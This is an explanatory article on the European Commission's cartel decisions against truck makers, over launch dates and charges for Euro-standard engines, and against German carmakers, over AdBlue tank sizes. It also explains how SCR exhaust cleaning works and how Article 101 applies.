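# Collusion among manufacturers to slow emissions technology in European trucks and cars

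## Diesel exhaust, the Euro standards and European cartel law

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, has twice punished vehicle makers for agreeing with each other how fast or how well to clean diesel exhaust. In July 2016 it fined the truck makers Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF a total of €2.93 billion for coordinating, over fourteen years, their prices, when to launch cleaner engines and what to charge for them. MAN was also in the cartel but paid nothing because it had revealed it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2016). A sixth maker, Scania, declined to settle and was fined €880 million a year later, as EUbusiness reported in *EU fines VW's Scania EUR 880m for trucks cartel* (2017). In July 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for colluding over the tanks that feed a diesel car's exhaust-cleaning system.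 Daimler, which had informed the Commission of the collusion, was not fined.

### How diesel engines make NOx and how SCR removes it

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite injected fuel without a spark plug, and the burning gas drives the piston down. At such pressures and temperatures, some of the nitrogen in the air reacts with oxygen to form nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, together called nitrogen oxides or NOx.

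Engine designers must trade lower NOx against fuel economy and soot, as Cockerill (2026) explained in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, an English High Court ruling on claims by about 1.6 million diesel owners. Hot combustion with plenty of oxygen burns the fuel more completely, which produces less carbon monoxide, unburnt fuel and soot, but more NOx. Makers can feed part of the exhaust back into the cylinder, where it dilutes the oxygen and cools the combustion. This reduces NOx but generally worsens fuel economy and increases soot.

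NOx harms people directly, especially in towns, where most driving takes place. It also helps form fine particles and ground-level ozone, and the ozone is particularly bad for human health. When NOx settles on land and water, it acidifies them and overloads them with nutrients, which harms the species that live there.

Since the engine cannot easily burn cleanly in every respect at once, makers treat the exhaust after it has left the cylinder. The method at the centre of the car case is selective catalytic reduction, or SCR. It works in four steps:

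1. A separate tank holds AdBlue, a solution of urea in water that is also sold as diesel exhaust fluid.
2. An injector sprays AdBlue into the hot exhaust, in amounts that the engine's control computer sets. The heat breaks the urea down into ammonia. If the exhaust is too cool, the urea leaves solid white deposits instead, so the computer has to hold back until the system is warm.
3. The ammonia collects on the surface of a catalyst. NOx flowing past reacts with it and turns into nitrogen and water. The catalyst typically has to be above 180°C to work, and does best at around 350°C.
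4. Nitrogen, water vapour and whatever NOx is left over go out through the tailpipe. Too much AdBlue would send unused ammonia out with them, and ammonia is toxic as well.

According to Cockerill, a hot SCR catalyst with enough ammonia on it can remove more than 90% of the NOx. Some carmakers instead fitted a trap that stores NOx until a burst of extra fuel clears it. The trap was cheaper to install and needed no AdBlue, but SCR has since become dominant.

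SCR consumes AdBlue roughly in proportion to the NOx it removes. AdBlue is about one-third urea by weight. Each molecule of urea yields two of ammonia, and each of those removes about one molecule of NOx, so a litre of AdBlue can remove at most a little over half a kilogram of NOx. If a car's engine produces 0.5 grams of NOx per kilometre (an illustrative figure) and the car goes 20,000 km between AdBlue refills, cutting its emissions to 0.08 grams per kilometre takes between 15 and 16 litres, and cutting them to 0.04 grams takes about 17. Engineers express this consumption as the dosage, which is the AdBlue used as a percentage of the diesel burned.

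The size of the AdBlue tank therefore limits how much NOx a car can remove before a refill. Makers developing these cars did not want customers to have to refill the tank themselves, so they wanted it to last from one scheduled service to the next. Cockerill listed three ways to achieve this: fit a larger tank, make the engine produce less NOx, or inject less AdBlue per kilometre regardless of how much NOx the engine produces. Only the third lets more NOx out of the tailpipe.

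### The Euro standards

EU law caps the pollutants in exhaust through the Euro standards, which legislators have tightened in numbered steps, using Roman numerals for trucks and Arabic numerals for cars. The basic test for trucks is run on the engine outside the vehicle, so the limit is in grams per kilowatt-hour of work done. Cars are tested whole, with a limit in grams per kilometre. The truck limits below come from TransportPolicy.net's *EU: Heavy-duty: Emissions*, and the car limits from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007).

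| Standard | Binding on new types | Binding on all new vehicles or engines | NOx limit for diesels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro III (trucks) | October 2000 | October 2001 | 5.0 g/kWh |
| Euro IV (trucks) | October 2005 | October 2006 | 3.5 g/kWh |
| Euro V (trucks) | October 2008 | October 2009 | 2.0 g/kWh |
| Euro VI (trucks) | January 2013 | January 2014 | 0.4 g/kWh (0.46 in a test with changing loads) |
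| Euro 5 (cars) | September 2009 | January 2011 | 0.18 g/km |
| Euro 6 (cars) | September 2014 | September 2015 | 0.08 g/km |

The truck limit fell by more than 90% between Euro III and Euro VI. For cars, Euro 5 lowered the limit modestly from 0.25 g/km, and Euro 6 then cut it by more than half.

Each standard has two deadlines, both years after the law is adopted. The first applies to models newly submitted for approval, and the second to every new vehicle on sale. Legislators adopted Euro 6 in June 2007, more than seven years before its first deadline, and said in its preamble that early notice would give the industry "planning security". They had gone further with trucks. The European Parliament's *Air pollution* (1999) records that in April 1999 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose a NOx limit for 2008 that was 43% below the one for 2005, while recognising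 that the technology to meet it did not yet exist. The Council was relying on manufacturers to have the equipment ready in time.

The law also let manufacturers choose how to meet the limits. Regulators had expected the soot limits in Euro IV and V to make truck makers fit particle filters. Instead, manufacturers tuned their engines to produce little soot and a lot of NOx, which also saved fuel, and then removed the NOx with selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

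A Euro standard sets a minimum requirement and a deadline, and manufacturers are free to meet it early. From October 1999, a truck engine could qualify for a voluntary label, "enhanced environmentally friendly vehicle", if it met a NOx limit of 2.0 g/kWh, which became compulsory nine years later. For cars, national authorities had to accept a Euro 6 model from July 2007 if its maker asked. From January 2011 until September 2015, member states could also subsidise cars that already met Euro 6, up to the extra cost of the equipment.

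A manufacturer can also make cars that emit less than the limit, which the Commission calls over-fulfilment. A car that emits 0.04 g/km is as legal as one that emits 0.08 g/km, and its maker can advertise the difference. The standards leave manufacturers free to compete by complying early or by going below the limit, and an agreement between rivals to do neither need not break any emissions rule.

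### Type approval and the laboratory test

The standards take effect through type approval. A maker submits a model to the authority of any one member state, which checks it against all the technical rules and issues a certificate valid throughout the EU. Each car built to that type then comes with a certificate of conformity, which the owner needs to register it. Makers choose the hardware long before approval. Cockerill gave the example of a Nissan that a customer may have bought in 2017. It had gained approval in 2013, and by the end of 2008 Nissan had made the basic decisions on how it would meet Euro 5. Makers choose the size of a tank similarly far ahead.

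Until 2017 a car's NOx figure came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers in a room at 20 to 30°C and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes, covering 11 km. The pattern began with four identical rounds of town driving at up to 50 km/h and ended with one faster stretch that reached 120 km/h. The average speed was about 34 km/h, and the car never had to accelerate hard. The laboratory averaged the emissions over the whole distance, and this average had to be within the limit.

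Engines work harder in real traffic than in the test, which covered almost none of the hard acceleration, hills, long motorway drives and frosty starts of ordinary driving. The parties before Cockerill generally accepted that the test was a "blunt instrument". The legislators had seen the weakness too, and wrote in the preamble to the 2007 law that revisions might be needed to make emissions on the road match those measured at approval. The law also required makers to limit emissions effectively in normal use, but the figures of 0.18 and 0.08 applied only in the laboratory.

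*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses data on the European car market from 2007 to 2018. It found that diesels tested on the road exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of three on average, and that more than 70% of them were over it. These figures cover the whole industry, including makers that had no part in the German agreement, so they do not on their own measure the agreement's effect.

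The EU introduced road tests in stages. For new types of car, monitoring with portable equipment attached to the exhaust began in April 2016, and the test became compulsory in September 2017. It lasts 90 to 120 minutes, split about equally between town, country and motorway driving. The first numerical limits for road tests were looser than the laboratory limits and have tightened since. Road testing of trucks began earlier, in 2013, as part of Euro VI.

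The truck and car cartels are distinct from the scandal over defeat devices, software that cheats emissions tests. The European Commission's investigation found no link between such devices and the truck cartel, EUbusiness reported. The 2021 car decision rested on the coordination of tank sizes and refill ranges and the exchange of estimates of AdBlue consumption, not on defeat devices, according to a letter from the Commission's competition department dated the same day (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021).

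### Article 101 and who enforces it

Both groups of manufacturers broke Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their trade associations and "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition.

An agreement in this sense can be a shared understanding, without a contract or signature. A concerted practice requires even less. Rivals engage in one when they coordinate instead of deciding independently, even if they never reach an agreement. They might, for instance, tell each other what they plan to do, so that each knows something about the others' plans that a competitor would normally have to guess.

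The words "object or effect" affect what the Commission must prove. It must establish an agreement's effects on the market unless the agreement is a restriction by object, meaning one so harmful by nature that no such proof is needed.

Paragraph 1 goes on to give examples. Point (a) covers price fixing, the classic cartel offence, and point (b) covers agreements that limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment. Point (b) is included because buyers lose when rivals agree to hold back a better product, just as they do when rivals agree to charge more. The Commission referred to point (b) in the car case and treated the conduct as a restriction by object, as the law firm Bristows noted in *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act*. The case was the first in which the EU condemned a cartel solely for restricting technical development,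 with no price fixing or customer sharing, according to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021).

Paragraph 3 provides a way out. An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions together:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
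- it contains no restriction that the benefit does not require;
- it does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The companies must prove all this. The exemption matters to engineers because rivals in the car industry often have good reasons to work together, on common parts or on the filling stations a new fluid needs. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021) presents the car decision as a warning about technical cooperation that is anti-competitive and has no efficiency gains to justify it.

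The Commission's competition department investigates suspected cartels and can search company offices without warning, as it did with the truck makers in January 2011. The Commission then decides the case and sets the fine, and the companies can challenge the decision before the EU's courts. Because most cartels are secret, the Commission gives immunity from fines to the first member to report one. Later members can get reduced fines, known as leniency, by supplying important evidence. Companies that admit their part in a settlement get a further 10% off their fines.

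In the years of the two cartels, the EU wrote the emissions standards, but national authorities approved the vehicles, and each member state was responsible for setting penalties for makers that broke the rules. The Commission could fine carmakers for agreeing on how clean their exhaust would be, but not for breaking the emissions limits.

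## How the truck makers fixed dates and charges for cleaner engines

The truck cartel began in January 1997, when senior managers met at what Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, later called a "cosy hotel" in Brussels, according to The Brussels Times' *Truck producers in Europe sentenced to pay record fine for price collusion*. It ended on 18 January 2011, the day Commission inspectors began searching the companies' offices. The members were MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco, DAF and Scania. Together they sold more than nine in ten of Europe's medium trucks (6 to 16 tonnes) and heavy trucks (over 16 tonnes), according to *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on fining Scania for participating in trucks cartel* (Vestager, 2017).

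The facts come mainly from two Commission decisions. The 2016 decision is short because the five makers that settled had admitted the conduct. It has 136 recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the Commission's findings and reasons. The 2017 decision against Scania, which fought its case, has more than 400. These counts come from the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Royal Mail Group Limited v DAF Trucks Limited & Others* (2020), a British ruling on which of the Commission's findings the makers can still dispute when truck buyers sue them. The General Court (2022), the EU court that heard Scania's challenge, examined the minutes, notes, faxes and emails behind the 2017 decision and quoted several of them. It blanked out the other makers' names, so readers often can't tell which company a writer worked for.

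### Three levels of contact

Truck makers could lawfully learn a good deal about each other's orders, delivery times and prices, but not what a rival would do next. The Commission singled out planned changes to gross list prices, which are factory prices before any discounts. The six makers told each other these plans through three groups of employees.

Senior managers from the head offices met several times a year from 1997 to 2004. They met at industry association premises, trade fairs and product demonstrations, and also held some meetings purely for the cartel, according to The Mover's *Summary Of European Commission Settlement Decision In Truck Cartel Case* (2017). They discussed future increases in gross list prices and sometimes agreed on them. They occasionally discussed net prices, the prices hauliers in a particular country actually paid, and when the euro arrived they discussed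 reducing rebates. They also agreed on launch dates and charges for cleaner engines at these meetings.

Less senior head-office staff met from 2000 to 2008, mostly to exchange technical information. They knew that colleagues in Germany were exchanging prices, and at a meeting in July 2001 they described those exchanges as going "too far" and as "potentially dangerous". They agreed to share only product and technical information, but in Lyon in February 2005 one maker told the others that it was about to raise the price of a model by 5%. Scania objected that a trade magazine had already published the news, but the article covered only the United Kingdom.

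The German subsidiaries became the main channel from 2004, although their exchanges had started earlier, as the worries of July 2001 show. Contacts became more formal and moved to email, but the topics stayed the same, according to a European Commission statement (2016). At the end of 2004, for example, a DAF employee emailed the other German subsidiaries to ask for their planned gross price increases for 2005, and a few days later everyone received a compiled list. Most of the makers also swapped configurators, computer programs that calculate a truck's gross price with any combination of options. A maker could use a rival's configurator to compare prices for equivalent trucks and see which features were standard and which cost extra. The last exchange on price increases that the Commission described concerned the winter of 2010 to 2011.

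Information passed between the German subsidiaries and the head offices in several ways. The two groups often met at the same time and place to prepare for trade fairs, and some head-office employees organised the German exchanges themselves. In August 2004 staff from both levels met in Munich and exchanged future German prices and launch dates for cleaner trucks. One maker's employee put the results into a PowerPoint presentation, which went to that company's head office. After another Munich meeting, in July 2005, a head-office employee asked counterparts at other companies for their price lists. One of them replied that his company preferred to keep price exchanges at the German level, and named the colleagues to contact.

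The Commission did not claim that the senior managers had held joint meetings with either of the other groups. It linked them to the rest of the cartel because they worked for the same companies, discussed the same subjects and met during some of the same years. Scania later disputed this link.

### The Euro III agreement

Head-office representatives of all the settling makers met in Brussels on 6 April 1998. According to recital 52 of the settlement decision, they "agreed not to offer EURO 3 standard compliant trucks before it was compulsory". They also agreed on a range for the extra charge for such trucks.

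The Commission relied on the minutes of the same meeting in recital 103 of the Scania decision. The General Court concluded from them that the participants had exchanged prices and launch timetables, agreed to hold the technology back until the law required it, and discussed how to pass on the cost. It inferred that Scania had taken part, because the minutes referred to "all members" of the group.

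Recital 52 gives no figures for the range. A range leaves each maker more choice than a single fixed charge, but each maker still knows roughly the least its rivals will charge, and so how far it can raise its own price without being undercut.

Euro III was not yet law when the makers met. Eight months later, in December 1998, ministers agreed on the truck limits for 2000 and 2005, which still needed the European Parliament's approval, DieselNet reported. The ministers' deal let governments give tax incentives for vehicles that met the new standards before they became compulsory, but the truck makers had already agreed not to sell any that early. If all six kept to this agreement, a haulier could have got the incentive only by buying from the small part of the market outside the cartel.

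This is the firmest finding about emissions technology in either decision. The five makers admitted it, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal held that they could not contest it in later damages claims.

### Euro IV: an agreed date that did not hold

The senior managers chose their own date to start selling Euro IV trucks. They met in Gothenburg on 10 and 11 April 2003, around an industry association meeting. One participant noted that another maker and Scania "can introduce earlier, but don't want to". On 8 May a participant faxed the others to confirm that sales would start in September 2004. The sender wrote, "Very clearly, we should not offer it before this date in sales," and asked anyone who could not commit to reply by fax.

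September 2004 was 13 months before Euro IV applied to new engine types and 25 months before it applied to all new engines. The makers had agreed in 1998 to wait for the legal deadline, but this time they agreed to start together before it, which still prevented any of them from gaining a lead.

One maker went against the group and introduced its Euro IV technology before September. On 16 September 2004 a senior manager at another company emailed the group that he would not attend its next meeting, in Hanover. He complained that some colleagues had tried to damage the industry's image in their communication about Euro IV and V, and called this "intolerable". The maker that had launched early later told the Commission that its launch had angered him. The senior managers' meetings stopped after that.

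Scania denied that there had been any agreement. It cited another maker's explanation that the Gothenburg notes merely recorded a shared expectation that Euro IV engines would probably not arrive before September 2004. The sender of the angry email also swore that no agreement existed and that he had written it because of tensions between two of the companies. Scania added that it had announced its first Euro IV engine at a press conference on 31 March 2004 and that nobody had protested.

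The General Court gave more weight to documents written at the time than to explanations prepared years later for the investigation. The press conference did not help Scania's case either, because the press release gave September 2004 as the launch date for the company's 420-horsepower Euro IV engines, as the makers had agreed.

The Commission had been more cautious in the settlement decision, which described Gothenburg as a discussion of prices and of how to introduce Euro IV. The decision also made a general finding that the makers had agreed on dates and charges between 1997 and 2004, but the Competition Appeal Tribunal found it unclear whether that finding covered anything beyond Euro III. The finding of an agreed date for Euro IV therefore rests on the Scania case. The fax strongly supports it, since the sender asked the others to confirm a commitment.

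### Exchanges on Euro V and Euro VI

After September 2004, the evidence is mostly of makers telling each other their plans, with no recorded promise to follow a common plan. On 2 December 2004, an employee of Scania's German subsidiary emailed competitors to ask when they would deliver Euro IV and V engines, and at what gross price. One replied that the extra charges would be €11,500 for Euro IV and €14,800 for Euro V. In the same week, a maker gave €5,410 as its charge for moving from Euro III to Euro IV. The Scania employee sent the collected answers to the competitors on 17 December.

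If those quotations covered comparable trucks, one charge for Euro IV was more than twice the other, which does not look like a common tariff. The figures were still useful, because a maker planning a low charge could see that it had room to ask for more.

The truck makers discussed sales as well as plans at their meeting in Munich on 4 and 5 July 2005. An employee who attended reported to colleagues that Scania already had 2,000 orders for Euro IV engines and would soon show a full range of them, with some Euro V engines. He also passed on information from another maker that Scania's customers were not disputing the price increase for Euro V, and that 6,000 Euro V trucks had already been sold. Knowing that buyers accept a higher charge helps a rival that is about to set its own. In the settlement decision, the Commission described the cartel's aim as removing uncertainty about the makers'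 behaviour "and ultimately the reaction of customers".

German subsidiaries again discussed launch dates and prices for Euro IV and V in September 2005, along with price increases for 2006. They discussed the charges for these standards again in April 2006 and March 2008.

In July 2009 an employee of one maker suggested Euro VI for the agenda of a September meeting that Scania's German subsidiary was organising, and asked, "are we allowed and do we want to talk about this?" At the meeting, on 17 and 18 September, the makers told each other when they would introduce Euro VI technology and shared their price increases for 2010. The standard's first deadline was more than three years away. Scania did not dispute the evidence about this meeting. The General Court described the discussion as an exchange of information, and neither decision contains an example of an agreement to delay Euro VI.

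### Why the date and the charge belonged together

The Commission treated launch dates as price information. When a maker brought out a model that met a new standard, it raised the gross list price to cover the extra equipment. A rival that knew the launch date therefore knew when the price would rise, and if it also knew the charge, it knew by how much.

The makers had a commercial reason to agree on both the date and the charge. If they had agreed only on a charge, one of them could have launched a year early, offered hauliers a cleaner truck that qualified for a tax incentive, and forced the others to bring their own engines forward. If they had agreed only on a date, one could have absorbed part of the cost and taken customers from those that passed it on in full. Agreeing on both meant that no maker had to pay for the new equipment earlier than the others or worry about being the only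 one to raise its price.

The Euro III agreement set both a date and a charge. For Euro IV, the Gothenburg fax gives a date but no charge, and the figures that the German subsidiaries exchanged that December were far apart. The makers were less protected from competition with each other than they had been for Euro III, but more than if they had not talked.

### From the factory list to the buyer

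A haulier does not pay the gross list price. Scania's prices, for example, pass through four steps:

1. Scania's headquarters sets a factory gross price for every component of a truck, including the engine.
2. A national distributor, such as Scania's German subsidiary, buys at a discount from that list. It adds its margin and issues its own gross price list to dealers.
3. A dealer negotiates a substantial discount from the distributor's list.
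4. The customer pays the dealer's cost plus the dealer's margin and any customisation, less whatever discount the customer can obtain.

Suppose that headquarters adds €10,000 to the factory list price for a cleaner engine (all figures are illustrative). A distributor with a 40% discount pays €6,000 of that and marks it up by 50%, adding €9,000 to its own list price. The dealer gets 25% off, pays €6,750 and adds an 8% margin, so the haulier pays about €7,300 more than before. A large fleet that negotiates a further €3,000 off pays about €4,300 more. The discounts reduce the charge, but it still raises the price from which everyone negotiates. If every maker adds a similar charge, the haulier also has no cheaper offer to bargain with.

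The Commission concluded that all prices in the chain derive directly or indirectly from the factory price list. It also acknowledged that a rise in list prices might not change the final price in the same proportion, or at all.

Scania stressed that weakness. According to the General Court's *Report for the Hearing*, a summary of both sides' arguments, Scania said that a truck has thousands of possible configurations, the engine is only a small part of the price, and independent bargaining at each stage breaks the link between the list price and what the buyer pays. Scania argued that gross prices therefore gave competitors no useful information. The Commission replied that headquarters owned almost all of Scania's national distributors in Europe outright, so the distributors could not bargain as independent companies would.

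Scania also said that the lists its German employees shared were already in force, but the court found that the exchanges of December 2004 were about increases for 2005 and those of September 2005 were about increases for 2006. It also noted that an exchange can have an anti-competitive object without being directly connected to the price the final buyer pays. The Commission therefore did not have to show that any haulier had paid more, and the decisions do not establish how much of any charge reached buyers.

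*Truckmakers may still gain from cartel*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, cites estimates that compliance cost $426 per truck for Euro III, $4,197 for Euro IV, $4,657 for Euro V and $6,937 for Euro VI, all measured from Euro II. By these estimates, going from Euro IV to Euro V cost less than $500, whereas the maker that answered Scania in December 2004 planned to charge €3,300 more for Euro V than for Euro IV. The gap suggests that the planned charge exceeded the cost of compliance, but the charge is a list price before discounts, and the cost estimates may leave out development or a normal profit.

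The group also points to a €10,000 premium on early Euro VI trucks, compared with an additional cost it estimates at €2,000. Euro VI became binding two years after the cartel ended, so the cartel may explain only part of that premium, or none of it.

### Early launches and the claim of delay

Transport & Environment stated as fact that the makers had delayed cleaner technology. The Commission similarly wrote of a "coordinated delay" in the Scania decision. Yet EUbusiness reported that the Commission also said the makers had not colluded to evade the new standards or cheat on them. The Commission's two statements are compatible because the makers gave up only the freedom to comply early under the Euro III agreement.

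It is harder to establish whether the collusion delayed cleaner trucks. Scania argued before the General Court that it did not, because a new emissions system takes six or seven years to develop and talking about launch dates could hardly slow that work down. It added that all the makers had launched before the legal deadlines, on widely varying dates, and that almost nobody wanted a cleaner truck before it was compulsory.

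The court did not decide whether there had been a delay. It held that Scania had misunderstood the case, which rested on the link between launch dates and prices, not on any obstacle to new technology. Different launch dates did not disprove collusion, since makers that exchange their plans can each use what they learn without acting in the same way.

Evidence from the makers' own meetings counts against part of Scania's argument, because it suggests that hauliers did buy cleaner trucks early when makers offered them. By July 2005, three months before the Euro IV standard first became binding, Scania had 2,000 orders for Euro IV engines. At the same meeting, 6,000 Euro V trucks were reported sold, more than three years before that standard first became binding.

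These sales also limit how long the cartel could have delayed Euro IV and V. Makers were selling both before the deadlines, and one had launched Euro IV before the agreed date. Any delay to Euro IV could only have lasted from when the engines were ready until that early launch or, for the makers that kept to the agreement, until September 2004. The Gothenburg notes suggest that at least two makers could have launched sooner, but do not show how much sooner.

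A real delay is more likely for Euro III, because the makers agreed to wait until the law required the new engines. If an engine takes six or seven years to develop, as Scania said, the makers were well into the work on Euro III by April 1998, two and a half years before its first deadline. The agreement came too late to hold back much of the research, but it could keep finished engines off the market. Measuring that effect would require knowing when each maker's engines were ready and whether it kept to the agreement. The Commission did not have to find out, because it treated the cartel as a restriction by object. If Scania's claim that every maker launched before the deadlines holds for Euro III, some of them broke the agreement.

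### Scania's case against a single infringement

Autovista24's *Scania denies any wrongdoing as EU Commission hands out heavy fine* reported the company's public denial. Scania accepted in court, however, that its German subsidiary had exchanged competitive information with rivals, including gross prices charged in Germany. The dispute was over whether those exchanges were part of the same offence as the senior managers' meetings.

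The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. The senior managers had stopped meeting in September 2004, six years before an informant first approached the Commission. Scania argued that if their meetings had been a separate offence, it would have been too late to fine anyone for them. The Euro III and Euro IV agreements, which came from those meetings, would then have gone unpunished.

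Scania said that the contacts took place in three separate circles and that the Commission had not identified anyone at Scania who knew of all three. It called the supposed shift from head offices to German subsidiaries a theoretical construction with no mechanism behind it. It said the German participants trained salespeople, had no say over prices, talked mainly about technical matters and shared prices that applied only in Germany. Scania also said it saw no evidence that it had attended any senior managers' meetings during two 17-month periods, beginning in September 1998 and November 2001.

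The Commission answered that the same six companies had exchanged the same kinds of information about the same products for fourteen years, and that only the employees and methods had gradually changed. It assessed knowledge at the company level, so it did not need to find one employee who had known everything.

The General Court agreed that the contacts could form one infringement even if some would have been legal on their own. The Commission had to show that they served an overall plan with a single aim, in this case to reduce uncertainty about future prices, launch dates and charges. The court accepted the documents that linked head-office staff to the German subsidiaries. For the senior managers, it relied on thinner evidence, namely that the same companies had discussed the same subjects during overlapping periods, though Scania had not disputed the overlap in companies or periods.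 The General Court dismissed Scania's challenge in February 2022, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the company's appeal in 2024.

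## How the German carmakers agreed on the size of the AdBlue tank

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated their plans for the AdBlue tank. Their case involved no prices, costs or quantities, whereas the truck makers coordinated when to sell cleaner engines and what to charge for them. The carmakers agreed on small tanks at a meeting on 25 June 2009, which the European Commission counted as the start of the infringement. It set the end at 1 October 2014, when the companies met and confirmed that they would not be able to agree on a uniform size. Both dates are in the Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish version of its official summary of the decision.

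Carmakers were designing for Euro 6 in these years. The standard became binding on new types of car a month before the October meeting.

### Working groups since the 1990s

Engineers at the five carmakers had been meeting for many years before they discussed AdBlue. On 22 July 2017 the German news magazine Der Spiegel published extracts from documents about these meetings. Green members of the German parliament summarised its report in questions to the government, published with the answers as *Zusammenhang möglicher kartellrechtswidriger Absprachen deutscher Automobilhersteller mit Manipulationen an Dieselfahrzeugen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2017). More than 200 employees had reportedly met in 60 working groups and over 1,000 sessions, often secretly, to discuss vehicle development, costs, suppliers and markets.

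Much of this information came from the companies themselves. Volkswagen had described the cooperation to competition authorities in a letter that Der Spiegel saw, and Daimler had reported it too, according to Daily Sabah (2017). NZ Herald, quoting Der Spiegel, reported that Volkswagen wrote that the five carmakers had coordinated "at least since the Nineties" and that their engineers met several times a year. In Der Spiegel's view, the original purpose was to give German carmakers an edge over foreign rivals.

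In one of its examples, the makers had reportedly agreed that convertible roofs should open or close on the move only at speeds up to 50 km/h. Few buyers would choose a car on that basis, but the agreement worked like the later one on tanks. The engineers picked a level of performance that all five makers would offer, so no company had to spend money on doing better.

Rivals can also have sound reasons to work together on a new exhaust system, such as making sure one kind of pump nozzle fits every car. When she announced the 2021 decision, Vestager said the case was about "how legitimate technical co-operation went wrong", WhichCar reported.

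The German government told parliament in August 2017 that it knew nothing about the alleged working groups beyond press reports. It said it had no figures on the size of German makers' AdBlue tanks, and that its vehicle authority had never come across signs of collusion during type approval. EU approval rules set no tank size or level of AdBlue consumption, because an exhaust system is assessed only on its effect on emissions.

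The members of parliament also asked whether the five makers had settled on two suppliers for their tanks, and whether Audi had told the Commission of a board-level agreement on tank sizes. The government had no information on either point, and neither is among the findings in the Commission's summary.

### What the companies agreed

At the meeting on 25 June 2009, the companies agreed to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe, with a range of 10,000 km between refills. Assuming that a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km on average, they reckoned that most carmakers would need a tank of 8 to 10 litres.

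In 2011 the carmakers confirmed their medium-term goal of moving to smaller tanks in Europe, with shorter distances between refills. They kept coordinating planned tank sizes and ranges on that basis until October 2014. They also told each other the tank size, range and assumed AdBlue consumption of various models, so each company knew more about how the others planned to use SCR.

The companies knew that some of their models could remove more NOx than the law required in certain real driving conditions if they used more AdBlue. Using more would mean refilling sooner or fitting a larger tank. The companies shared the view that stricter rules would raise AdBlue consumption in any case. They signalled to each other that they would not aim to do better than the law required.

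A signal of this kind is weaker than a promise. The Commission's summary doesn't mention any commitment to keep emissions at the legal limit, or any way for the group to check. This makes little difference under Article 101, where a concerted practice is enough, but it suggests that the arrangement bound its members only loosely.

The carmakers also discussed bringing out models that met new requirements before the requirements became binding. The truck makers had agreed in 1998 not to do this for Euro III. For the carmakers, the Commission recorded only that the subject came up.

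Porsche attended throughout the period, although it did not develop SCR systems of its own in those years.

### How a tank limits the cleaning

EU rules require diesel cars with SCR to have a system that warns the driver when AdBlue is running low and eventually makes it impossible to operate the car with an empty tank. A carmaker that promises a certain distance between refills therefore has to make the AdBlue last that far. Once it has chosen the engine and tank size, it can do so only by injecting less AdBlue per kilometre.

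A car that burns 5 litres of diesel per 100 km and is serviced every 20,000 km burns 1,000 litres between services. If its 16-litre AdBlue tank has to last until the next service, it can use AdBlue at an average of 1.6% of the diesel burned. Dosing at 3% would take 30 litres, so the owner would have to refill the 16-litre tank after about 10,700 km.

The tank the carmakers agreed on in June 2009 was smaller but had to last only 10,000 km. At the same fuel consumption, the car burns 500 litres of diesel over that distance, so 8 to 10 litres of AdBlue gives a dosage of 1.6% to 2.0%. The table shows what different dosages require. The last column assumes that a litre of AdBlue removes at most 0.54 kg of NOx.

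| Dosage | AdBlue per 1,000 km | Tank for 10,000 km | Tank for 20,000 km | Most NOx it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0.8 litres | 8 litres | 16 litres | 0.43 g/km |
| 2.0% | 1.0 litre | 10 litres | 20 litres | 0.54 g/km |
| 3.0% | 1.5 litres | 15 litres | 30 litres | 0.81 g/km |

An engine that produces 0.5 g/km of NOx in the gentle laboratory test has to lose 0.42 g/km to meet the Euro 6 limit of 0.08. A dosage of 1.6% is just enough. If the same engine produces 1.0 g/km in hard driving, that dosage leaves almost 0.6 g/km in the exhaust, about seven times the laboratory limit. Bringing it down to 0.08 would take about 1.7 litres per 1,000 km, which means a 17-litre tank for 10,000 km or a 34-litre tank for 20,000 km. (The engine figures are illustrative.)

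Beating the limit in the laboratory takes very little extra AdBlue, so the size of the tank mainly restricts how well a car can clean its exhaust on the road. According to the Commission, the companies knew they could do better on the road.

Tank size limits a car's average AdBlue dosage but doesn't determine it, since a maker could fit a 30-litre tank and still program the car to inject very little. Tank size is also a poor guide to emissions when engines differ. BMW combined SCR with a trap that stores NOx, and the BMW Group said in 2017 that its cars therefore needed much less AdBlue than other makers' cars. If so, a BMW could emit as little NOx as a rival's car with a larger tank.

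The dosage, or the amount of AdBlue used relative to diesel, also depends on fuel consumption. A heavy car that burns 7 litres of diesel per 100 km and uses 0.8 to 1.0 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km has a dosage of only 1.1% to 1.4%. If a heavy car also produces more NOx per kilometre, a common figure for AdBlue consumption fits it poorly.

### Size, range and consumption

The three things that the companies coordinated are tied together by a simple equation:

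tank size = AdBlue consumption per kilometre × distance between refills

The Commission noted that the assumed average AdBlue consumption follows from the size of the tank and the distance between refills. By agreeing on both a tank size and a refill distance, the companies also settled roughly how much AdBlue their cars would use, whether or not anyone proposed a dosage.

An agreement only to limit tank size would have saved weight, and therefore fuel, and left more room for the rest of the car. But each maker could still have decided how to use its 8 or 10 litres of AdBlue. One might have injected more to clean the exhaust more thoroughly and asked customers to refill every 6,000 km, while another injected less and advertised 15,000 km between refills.

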